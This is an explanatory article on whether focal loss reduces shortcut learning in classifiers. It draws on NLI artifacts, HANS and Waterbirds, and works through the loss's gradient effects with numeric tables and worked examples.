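# Focal loss as a remedy for shortcut learning

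## Shortcuts and the tests that reveal them

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network learns to rely on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples.) One of the many remedies researchers have proposed is focal loss, a training objective borrowed from object detection that gives less weight to examples the network already gets right.

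In the standard definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on in-distribution test data but fails on out-of-distribution test data. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, so every regularity in the training set holds in them too. Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data in some systematic way. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting because an overfitted rule already fails on new in-distribution examples, while a shortcut does well on them and so goes undetected by the usual tests, which are in-distribution.

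Suppose a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs have water behind them. The rule "water in the background means waterbird" then works well in training, but it fails on a gull in a forest. Similarly, a text classifier trained to spot contradictions between sentences can rely on the word "never" if it appears mostly in contradictions. An example is shortcut-consistent if the rule gives its correct label, as with a gull over the sea, and shortcut-breaking if the rule gives the wrong one, as with the gull in the forest. Nothing in the photographs shows that the background is the wrong thing to use, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that it is a human judgement which rule is intended.

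### What standard training rewards

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Write $p_t$ for the probability it gives to the correct label of an example. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_t$$

It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, 0.69 when $p_t$ is one half, and 2.30 when $p_t$ is 0.1. Standard training looks for the parameters that make the average of this loss over all $N$ training examples as small as possible:

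$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_t^{(i)}$$

Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

A model can reach a low average loss by relying on a shortcut. Suppose that 95 of every 100 bird photographs are shortcut-consistent, and that a model uses only the background and gives the label it suggests a probability of 95%. Its average loss is about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that splits its probability evenly between the two labels. The background alone therefore removes about 70% of the loss before the model has learned anything about birds. The five shortcut-breaking photographs produce most of what is left (about 0.15 of the 0.20), so some pressure to learn more remains. Whether it is enough is an empirical question. Geirhos and colleagues are pessimistic, because in their account cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it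 has found a simple predictor.

### Sentence pairs and the cues in them

Much of the evidence on focal loss and shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI). The task is to label a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, or neutral if it could be either.

Two large training sets dominate the field. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. Some 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions, which served as premises, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly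 the same recipe for MultiNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. The training portion of 392,702 pairs covers only five of the genres. Test pairs are called "matched" if they come from those five and "mismatched" if they come from the other five.

This way of collecting data is efficient, but it leaves patterns in the sentences. A worker who has to invent hundreds of false sentences soon learns that the quickest way is to add "not" or "nobody" to a true one. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) documents several such patterns. Negation words are associated with contradiction. Explanations of purpose or cause are associated with neutral, since adding a motive is an easy way to write something plausible that the premise does not settle. Vague words such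 as "animal" or "outdoors" are associated with entailment. The SNLI instructions may have made this last pattern worse, since their sample caption had two dogs running through a field and their sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors."

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal about the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the task should be close to impossible, and always guessing the most common label scores about 35%. The classifier got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) documents similar cues in sentence pairs written by language models rather than crowd workers.

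A model may or may not learn to rely on a cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on MultiNLI, where the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain "never". They had a language model edit sentences to remove a cue while keeping the relation between the two sentences the same, then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. For BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, it fell for nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, did not rely on the contradiction cues that BERT used, even though it was trained on the same data.

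The hypothesis-only classifier also provides a simple test. Gururangan and colleagues put the pairs in each test set that it classified correctly without the premise into an "easy" subset and the rest into a "hard" one. The best of the three full NLI models they tried scored 93.4% on the easy subset of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard subset. On matched MultiNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

The pairs in this hard subset still contain cues. For instance, removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral pairs, so it becomes a new cue against contradiction. "Hard" here means that a separate model, which did not see the premise, got the pair wrong. In discussions of focal loss, a hard example is one where the model being trained currently gives the correct label a low probability. A pair can easily meet one definition and not the other.

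### HANS

The hard subset is still a slice of the ordinary test set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, went further and built a test on which particular shortcuts are bound to fail. They named it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three rules of thumb, all of which lead to the answer "entailment":

| Heuristic | Predict entailment whenever... | Pair where the rule is right | Pair where the rule is wrong |
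|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
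| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The three rules are nested, because every constituent of the premise is also a subsequence of it, and every subsequence uses only words from the premise. A model that has learned only the overlap rule will therefore fail the tests for all three.

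HANS has ten sentence templates for each of its three heuristics and 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000 pairs. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in sentences like these. A prediction of either one counts as non-entailment.

The design makes the scores easy to read. A model that follows the heuristics answers "entailment" every time. It gets 100% of the entailed pairs, 0% of the non-entailed pairs, and

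$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0\% = 50\%$$

overall. A coin would also score 50% overall, but it would get half of each kind. This is why the overall figure says little by itself, and why an improvement of a few points means something only once it is clear which half it came from.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI. All did well on the ordinary test set (BERT got 84%). On HANS, all four were nearly perfect on entailed pairs but mostly scored below 10% on non-entailed ones. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too: crowd workers averaged 76%, and linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the overlap rule does not explain their mistakes.

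HANS is still in use. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen, two families of open language models, classified 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed pairs correctly after fine-tuning on a small part of MultiNLI. Both scores are far above BERT's earlier ones but below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A model can learn the overlap rule from MultiNLI because few training pairs contradict it. McCoy and colleagues found that the rule gives the right label for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for 261. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) repeated the check in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* and also found only about 250 counterexamples. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" against "I care"), so a model can handle them by learning a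 second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. Only 128 of the 392,702 training pairs contradict the overlap rule without such a negation.

The shortage of counterexamples seems to be most of the explanation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the training data, the same models generally did very well on HANS. The exception was a model that ignores word order and so could not solve some of the pairs.

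### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is the image counterpart of HANS. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

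Label and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on average, with the groups weighted as in training, and 0% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the standard way and got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, so their model had learned a lot about birds but still relied on the background. The average could hardly have revealed this, because a 40-point drop in a group that makes up 1.2% of the data lowers the average by only half a point. Training accuracy didn't reveal it either, since it was 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

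The same measure works for text. Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs in their version of the split. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

Waterbirds contains label errors that matter for any method built around difficult examples. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script searched for species names without checking for whole words, so it found "tern" inside "Western" and labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Correcting this lowers the share of waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%, so roughly one "waterbird" in twelve was a landbird. Some of the 56 waterbirds on land may be mislabelled landbirds.

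### Where the shortcut-breaking examples are

Focal loss multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so its possible effect on a shortcut depends on whether the training set contains examples where the shortcut fails.

Training examples that contradict the shortcut may be rare, as in Waterbirds, where only 56 training images show waterbirds on land. Because the training set contains some of these examples, a method that finds them and increases their weight might reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut.

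Examples that would reveal a shortcut may be missing from both the training set and the ordinary test set. In a toy case, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network learned the corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but nobody could tell from its score on such pictures whether it had learned shape or position.

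Counterexamples to a shortcut may also turn up only at test time. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons around, the same network's accuracy fell to chance. This exposed the failure, but the training set still had no example whose weight could be raised to prevent it. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat the related case where some value of the cue never occurs in training as a separate problem, which they call attribute generalisation.

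*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compares the usual version of Waterbirds, in which 95% of training images follow the shortcut, with a 100% version, in which no training or validation image breaks it. The 100% comparison omits two established remedies that retrain only a network's last layer, because earlier work had shown that they fail without images that break the shortcut. The paper's own method exceeds 90% worst-group accuracy on both versions. It first trains the network on cut-out birds against random backgrounds, which adds the variety that the training set lacks. Reweighting can't add that variety, because it only changes how much the existing images count.

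## How the focal loss weights examples

Focal loss comes from object detection, the task of drawing a box around every object in an image and naming it. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for one-stage detectors. The most accurate detectors of the time had two stages. The first picked out one or two thousand promising regions, which removed most of the background, and the second classified those regions. A one-stage detector skips the first step and classifies a dense grid of about 100,000 boxes per image. This is simpler and can be faster, but background boxes can outnumber those containing objects by about 1,000 to 1.

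Most of the background is easy to recognise, but under cross-entropy even easy examples have some loss, and these small losses add up. Suppose a detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 for one object and 0.9 for each of 1,000 patches of background. The object's loss is 2.30 and each patch's is only 0.105, but the patches' losses total 105, which is 46 times the object's. Training then mostly makes the detector slightly more confident about sky and grass. Lin and colleagues concluded that this imbalance was the main reason one-stage detectors were less accurate.

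### The formula

Their remedy was to multiply the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes surer of the correct label:

$$\text{FL} = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\log p_t$$

The exponent $\gamma$ (gamma) is the focusing parameter. At $\gamma = 0$ the factor is 1 for every example, so focal loss equals cross-entropy. Higher values reduce the loss on easy examples more sharply. Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 2$, which makes the loss 100 times smaller at $p_t = 0.9$ and about 1,000 times smaller at $p_t = 0.968$. When $p_t$ is 0.5 or less, this setting divides the loss by at most four. In the example above, it reduces the object's loss from 2.30 to 1.87, while the total for the 1,000 patches falls from 105 to 1.05.

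In practice Lin and colleagues also used a class weight:

$$\text{FL} = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\log p_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ equals $\alpha$ for objects and $1-\alpha$ for background. The best $\alpha$ was 0.75 with plain cross-entropy but 0.25 with $\gamma = 2$, which gives objects the smaller weight even though they are the rarer class. This works because the focal factor already reduces the loss from easy background so much that objects don't need a larger weight. Later work on shortcuts drops $\alpha$ because it depends only on the label, so a gull over the sea and a gull in a forest would get the same weight.

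The exact formula does not seem to matter much. Lin and colleagues tried a second loss, with a different equation but a similar curve, and it worked almost as well as the focal loss. They expected similar results from any loss that gives little weight to examples the model already classifies well.

### RetinaNet

To test the loss, Lin and colleagues built a one-stage detector called RetinaNet and trained it on COCO, a standard set of photographs with labelled objects. They measured average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

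The first attempt to train RetinaNet, using ordinary cross-entropy, quickly diverged. When the network was initialized to give every box a 1% chance of containing an object, it reached 30.2 AP. Class weights raised this to 31.1, and focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ raised it to 34.0. Focal loss helped less with smaller values of $\gamma$ (31.4 AP at 0.1, 32.9 at 0.5) and with $\gamma = 5$ (32.2). A bigger RetinaNet reached 39.1 AP on COCO's test set, compared with 33.2 for the best earlier one-stage detector and 36.8 for the best two-stage one. A stronger base network raised this to 40.8.

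Those were records in 2017, but detectors have since far surpassed them. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, report more than 60 AP on COCO from a detector that runs in real time. The focal loss is still used to train newer models. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) uses the standard version to train a modern detector, and *SAM 3* (2025) lists the focal loss among the training losses for a model that finds and outlines whatever object a user names.

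There is good evidence that focal loss helps when a huge number of easy examples belong to one class. Lin and colleagues measured how the loss was distributed across examples in a trained RetinaNet, using about ten million background boxes and 100,000 boxes with objects. Gamma made little difference among the boxes with objects, where the hardest fifth accounted for roughly half of the loss whatever its value. Among the background boxes, raising gamma to 2 concentrated nearly all of the loss in a small fraction of them. MultiNLI has no dominant class, since its three labels are about equally common, so any benefit there has to come from an imbalance between easy and hard examples within each label.

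### What happens to the gradient

The figures of 100 and 1,000 describe the loss, but training depends on the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Focal loss shrinks an example's gradient by less than it shrinks its loss.

Write $p$ for $p_t$. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to $p$ are

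$$\frac{d\,\text{CE}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{FL}}{dp} = -\frac{(1-p)^{\gamma}}{p} - \gamma\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log\frac{1}{p}$$

The second has two terms because a rise in $p$ lowers focal loss in two ways. It lowers the cross-entropy, and it also lowers the factor in front. The network's parameters $\theta$ affect either loss only through $p$, so by the chain rule the gradients of the two losses differ only by the ratio of these derivatives:

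$$\nabla_\theta \text{FL} = g(p,\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta \text{CE}, \qquad g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log\frac{1}{p}$$

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, give this result for the last layer of a network, and the chain rule extends it to every other layer. With $\gamma = 2$ the numbers are:

| $p_t$ | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Loss, relative to cross-entropy | Gradient, relative to cross-entropy |
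|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 0.968 | 0.033 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

With $\gamma = 2$ and $p_t = 0.9$, the focal loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy, but its gradient is only about 35 times smaller. When $p_t$ is close to 1, $\log(1/p_t)$ is close to $1-p_t$, so the gradient ratio $g$ is close to $(1+\gamma)(1-p_t)^{\gamma}$. The loss ratio is $(1-p_t)^{\gamma}$, so for easy examples with $\gamma = 2$, the gradient ratio is about three times the loss ratio.

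At the other end of the table, moderately hard examples get slightly more weight. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, study the same function to work out which probabilities minimise the average focal loss. They prove that the function starts at 1 when $p = 0$, rises to a single peak and then falls to 0. With $\gamma = 2$, the peak is about 1.22, near $p = 0.10$, and the function drops below 1 at about $p = 0.30$.

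Focal loss increases the gradients of hard examples only over a limited range of $p_t$, and by at most 22% at this setting, so *Which Samples Should be Learned First* (2021) is only partly right to describe it as increasing the gradients of hard samples. At $p_t = 0.4$, where a model choosing between two labels gets the example wrong, the gradient is a fifth smaller than under cross-entropy. When the model is badly wrong, with $p_t$ near zero, the gradient is almost the same as under cross-entropy. Nearly all of the shift towards hard examples comes from shrinking the gradients of easy ones.

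Cross-entropy already gives more weight to hard examples. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score, which the network converts into a probability, has size $1-p_t$. The gradient for an example with $p_t = 0.1$ is therefore nine times as large as for one with $p_t = 0.9$. With focal loss and $\gamma = 2$, it is about 380 times as large.

In the detector example, the 1,000 background patches together contribute 111 times as much gradient as the one object under cross-entropy. Focal loss reduces this ratio to 2.6, so the background still contributes more gradient, even though its total focal loss is smaller (1.05, compared with 1.87 for the object).

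Focal loss changes only the length of each example's gradient, not its direction. *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) treats this as the main limitation of focal loss, because when the gradients of two classes pull a shared network in conflicting directions, the conflict remains. This is true of individual examples, but training updates the parameters using the average gradient over many examples. Focal loss can change the direction of that average because it shortens some gradients much more than others.

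A larger $\gamma$ lowers the crossing point, from $p = 1/e$ (about 0.37) at $\gamma = 1$ to about 0.2 at $\gamma = 5$. Mukhoti and colleagues warn against values much higher than that, because from $\gamma = 7$ the gradient is already close to zero at $p = 0.5$, so training can stall while the model's predictions are still uncertain.

### Weights that change during training

Since the weight depends on $p_t$, it depends on the model as well as the example. Suppose an example has a $p_t$ of 0.2 after the first pass through the data and 0.9 after the tenth. With $\gamma = 2$, its gradient multiplier falls from 1.16 to 0.029. If the model later gets worse at that example, the multiplier rises again.

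At the start of training, a two-label classifier typically gives each label a probability of about one half, so every example gets about the same multiplier, 0.60, and focal loss acts like cross-entropy with smaller steps. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) makes this point about data with a class imbalance of about 42 to 1. Gamma doesn't reduce the larger class's dominance until the model has learned to classify that class well.

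RetinaNet avoided this by initially predicting a 1% chance of an object in every box. Lin and colleagues did this to keep training stable, and it helped cross-entropy too. But it meant that background boxes started at a $p_t$ of 0.99, where focal loss cuts the gradient by a factor of more than 3,000. A classifier for sentence pairs or birds normally doesn't start with confident, correct predictions, so it has to learn something before focal loss can separate easy examples from hard ones.

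Mukhoti and colleagues compared the gradients under focal loss and cross-entropy in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The gradients were similar in size after 10 passes through the data, but those under focal loss were clearly smaller after 100 and 200 passes.

Class weights work quite differently, because the person training the model fixes them in advance from the number of examples in each class. The simplest choice is one divided by that number. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes a common refinement, the class-balanced loss, which gives a class with $n$ examples a weight proportional to

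$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives all classes equal weight, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weight approaches $1/n$. For any value of $\beta$, two examples with the same label get the same weight throughout training. *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (2026), which classifies texts by the language level they require, combines focal loss for the differences between examples with separate weights for the differences between levels.

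### Hard example mining

The idea of concentrating on examples the model currently gets wrong is much older than focal loss. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace it to face detectors of the mid-1990s. Researchers trained a detector on all the faces and a small random set of background patches, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set and retrained it.

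Pausing training to search for mistakes is slow with a neural network, which needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore put the search inside each update. Their method runs all of the roughly 4,000 candidate regions from two images through the network, sorts them by loss and removes near-duplicates. It then updates the network on only the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. On a standard benchmark, this raised one detector's accuracy by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rules. It also made a fixed quota of objects and background unnecessary, because if training neglects a class, the losses in that class rise until the method starts picking its examples.

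Focal loss has the same self-correcting property, but it weights examples on a sliding scale, whereas hard example mining uses a cutoff. With a cutoff, an example that just misses the top 128 has no influence on that update. Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches on RetinaNet and got 36.0 AP with focal loss and 32.8 with the best version of hard example mining they found. They also tried a loss that is exactly zero above a certain $p_t$, but training was too unstable to give meaningful results. This suggests that a small contribution from easy examples is still useful, at least in detection.

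### Robust losses

Some researchers give less weight to examples with a high loss, because when many training labels are wrong, a high loss may mean that the example is mislabeled. Statisticians call losses that do this robust, and Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as having the opposite effect.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, propose a robust loss that is easy to compare with focal loss:

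$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1-p_t^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

The gradient of Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy loss is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by $p_t^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, a value they use in their experiments, the multiplier is 0.20 at $p_t = 0.1$ and 0.93 at $p_t = 0.9$. For focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the multipliers at the same two points are 1.22 and 0.029. Zhang and Sabuncu also describe a truncated version that ignores any example whose $p_t$ is below a threshold, the opposite of hard example mining.

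The robustness comes with slower learning from hard examples, because the model gives them little weight. At $q = 1$ the loss becomes the mean absolute error, which removes all of cross-entropy's extra emphasis on hard examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data with this loss, whereas it reached 39.92% after seven passes with cross-entropy. Smaller values of $q$ are a compromise, but in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) find the existing versions prone to underfitting on complex datasets and propose a reformulation that is easier to optimise.

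Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, point out that methods for imbalanced data and methods for noisy data contradict each other. The first give more weight to examples with a high loss, because they are more likely to come from the rare class, and the second give more weight to examples with a low loss, because their labels are more likely to be right. A dataset can easily be both imbalanced and noisy, as Waterbirds is. A waterbird on land and a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird can both have a $p_t$ of 0.05, and focal loss then gives them the same weight.

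Ren and colleagues argue that the training loss alone cannot determine which examples to favour, so they also use a small set of examples with clean, balanced labels. At each step, their method gives more weight to training examples whose gradients point the same way as the gradient on the clean set. This takes about three times as long as ordinary training, and someone has to supply the clean set. Debiased focal loss instead takes its weights from a second model that can use only the shortcut.

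## The argument that down-weighting easy examples weakens a shortcut

Rajič and colleagues thought focal loss worth trying against shortcuts largely because it needs no second model. They start from an analogy with object detection, where background outnumbers objects much as examples that follow a shortcut outnumber those that break it. If focal loss can stop easy background from outweighing a few objects, it may also stop thousands of gulls over the sea from outweighing a few gulls in forests.

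The analogy is fairly close. Lin and colleagues argue that most easy background examples contribute no useful learning signal and that, in bulk, they can lead to a degenerate model. Similarly, once a network can classify waterbirds by the water behind them, it learns very little from one more waterbird on water. A network that uses only the scenery is degenerate in much the same way as a detector that labels every box "background".

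Shortcut learning differs from object detection in three ways, though. A detector's training labels show which boxes are background, but no label marks a photograph as shortcut-breaking, so focal loss has to rely on $p_t$ alone. A patch of sky is easy to classify as background because it contains no object, while a waterbird on water may be easy only because the model relies on the water. Finally, Lin and colleagues only needed their detector to do well on more photographs of the same kind, whereas a remedy for shortcuts has to work on data where the relation between cue and label has changed.

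### The five premises

Rajič and colleagues state two assumptions: that the network gives shortcut-breaking examples a low $p_t$, and that it doesn't memorise them. They offer the idea as a hypothesis to test. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. The network learns the shortcut early, so shortcut-consistent examples become easy. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, observed this in image classifiers, and LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved it for a two-layer network on an artificial task.
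2. The training set contains shortcut-breaking examples, and these stay hard. They may be scarce: in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, blond men make up only 1% of the training faces, according to *FairDropout* (2025).
3. The network does not simply memorise the shortcut-breaking examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) gives a reason for doubt, since a large network can reach zero training error by using the shortcut for most examples and memorising the rest.
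4. A larger share of the gradient makes the network learn other features. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) describes earlier theory in which reweighting does not change where a long enough training run ends, although it can help early on.
5. The features it learns instead hold out of distribution. They might be another shortcut, like the negation rule in MultiNLI.

Some of the best recent evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment without focal loss. Chou and Hoang (*When Data Imbalance Helps*, 2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, using data in which the largest number alone gave the right answer 90% of the time. Once the networks had learned this shortcut, the examples where it fails produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the others, and 23 of 30 runs of a two-layer network reached perfect accuracy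 on such examples. One-layer networks almost never did, so the extra gradient was not enough by itself.

### Why the idea is attractive

Most remedies for shortcuts require someone to know what the shortcut is. To train on groups such as "waterbird on land", someone has to label the background of every photograph as well as the bird. Nam and colleagues point out that the workers who do this must clearly understand the shortcut, and that finding it can take a careful study of its own. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI to target three rules they had already identified. Debiased focal loss, introduced in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), requires someone to design a second model to capture the shortcut.

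Focal loss requires none of this. It works with any classifier and any dataset, and as Rajič and colleagues note, using it only means substituting one loss function for another. In practice, that takes about one line of code. However, someone still has to choose gamma. If the benefit appears only on out-of-distribution data, choosing gamma well requires validation examples that break the shortcut, and these are hard to collect without knowing what the shortcut is.

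### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 10,000 bird photographs, 9,900 shortcut-consistent and 100 shortcut-breaking. Partway through training, the network has a $p_t$ of 0.95 on each consistent photograph and 0.1 on each breaking one. How much does each group influence the next update?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, answer this kind of question by adding up the sizes of the gradients with respect to the network's raw scores (logits). Under cross-entropy, each example contributes in proportion to $1-p_t$. Under focal loss, it contributes in proportion to $g(p_t,\gamma)(1-p_t)$, where $g$ is the gradient multiplier from the previous section. The shortcut-breaking share is therefore

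$$\text{cross-entropy:}\quad \frac{100 \times 0.9}{9{,}900 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.9} = \frac{90}{585} = 15.4\%$$

$$\text{focal loss, } \gamma = 2:\quad \frac{100 \times 1.102}{9{,}900 \times 0.000369 + 100 \times 1.102} = \frac{110.2}{113.9} = 96.8\%$$

Smaller values of $\gamma$ have a smaller effect (37% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 68% at $\gamma = 1$). Nearly all the change comes from the consistent photographs, whose contribution shrinks by a factor of about 136.

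A very simple network that adds up two cues, the background and the bird's shape, illustrates why the share matters. Shape always points to the correct label, but the background does so only in the consistent photographs. If the network gives shape a weight $s$ and the background a weight $b$, its score for the correct label is $s+b$ on a consistent photograph and $s-b$ on a breaking one. Weights of $s = 0.37$ and $b = 2.57$ produce the probabilities above, so this network relies mostly on the background.

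Raising $s$ lowers the loss on every photograph. Raising $b$ lowers it on the consistent ones and raises it on the breaking ones. The push on $s$ is therefore the sum of the two groups' gradients, and the push on $b$ is the difference between them:

| | Push on the shape weight | Push on the background weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 495 + 90 = 585 | 495 − 90 = +405 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 3.6 + 110.2 = 114 | 3.6 − 110.2 = −107 |

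The next update with cross-entropy makes the network rely more on the background, whereas with focal loss the network relies less on it and the shape weight keeps growing. This example is the strongest case for the argument. As the shape weight grows, the consistent photographs become easier, so cross-entropy would eventually correct this simple network too, but focal loss starts the correction sooner.

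### Changing the example

This simple network is a favourable case for focal loss because it has already learned the shortcut, can use shape as easily as the background, and cannot memorise individual photographs. Changing the example shows how much the argument depends on each of these premises.

At the start of training, focal loss acts like cross-entropy, and the shortcut-breaking share is 1% under both. Focal loss therefore can't prevent the network from starting to learn the shortcut. It can only help the network unlearn it later, which may be difficult. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups' gradients narrowed late in standard training, but by then the biased model was hard to correct.

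Without the 100 shortcut-breaking photographs, focal loss has no counterexamples to amplify, whatever the value of gamma. In the simple network, the weights for shape and background get exactly the same update, and focal loss only makes that update smaller. Real photographs vary more, so focal loss would still emphasise some of them, such as blurred ones, but a blurred gull over the sea is still consistent with the rule that water means waterbird.

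Memorisation is a more serious problem, because it can happen even when the training set has plenty of useful examples. A large network can learn to recognise a particular gull in a forest by some irrelevant detail, such as a branch in the corner of the picture. Its $p_t$ on that photograph then rises, although it would still misclassify a new gull in a forest. If the 9,900 consistent photographs stay at 0.95, the shortcut-breaking share changes as follows:

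| $p_t$ on the shortcut-breaking photographs | Share under cross-entropy | Share under focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.4% | 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 89.1% |
| 0.8 | 3.9% | 37.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.20% | 0.008% |

Focal loss gives the shortcut-breaking photographs a larger share than cross-entropy does only while they are harder than the rest. Once the network has memorised them and gives their correct labels a probability of 0.99, their share is about 25 times smaller than under cross-entropy. Something similar can happen with fixed weights. Zhao and colleagues used such weights to balance the two groups in a set of coloured digits, but the network soon memorised the few shortcut-breaking images, and the gradient from those images fell below that from the others.

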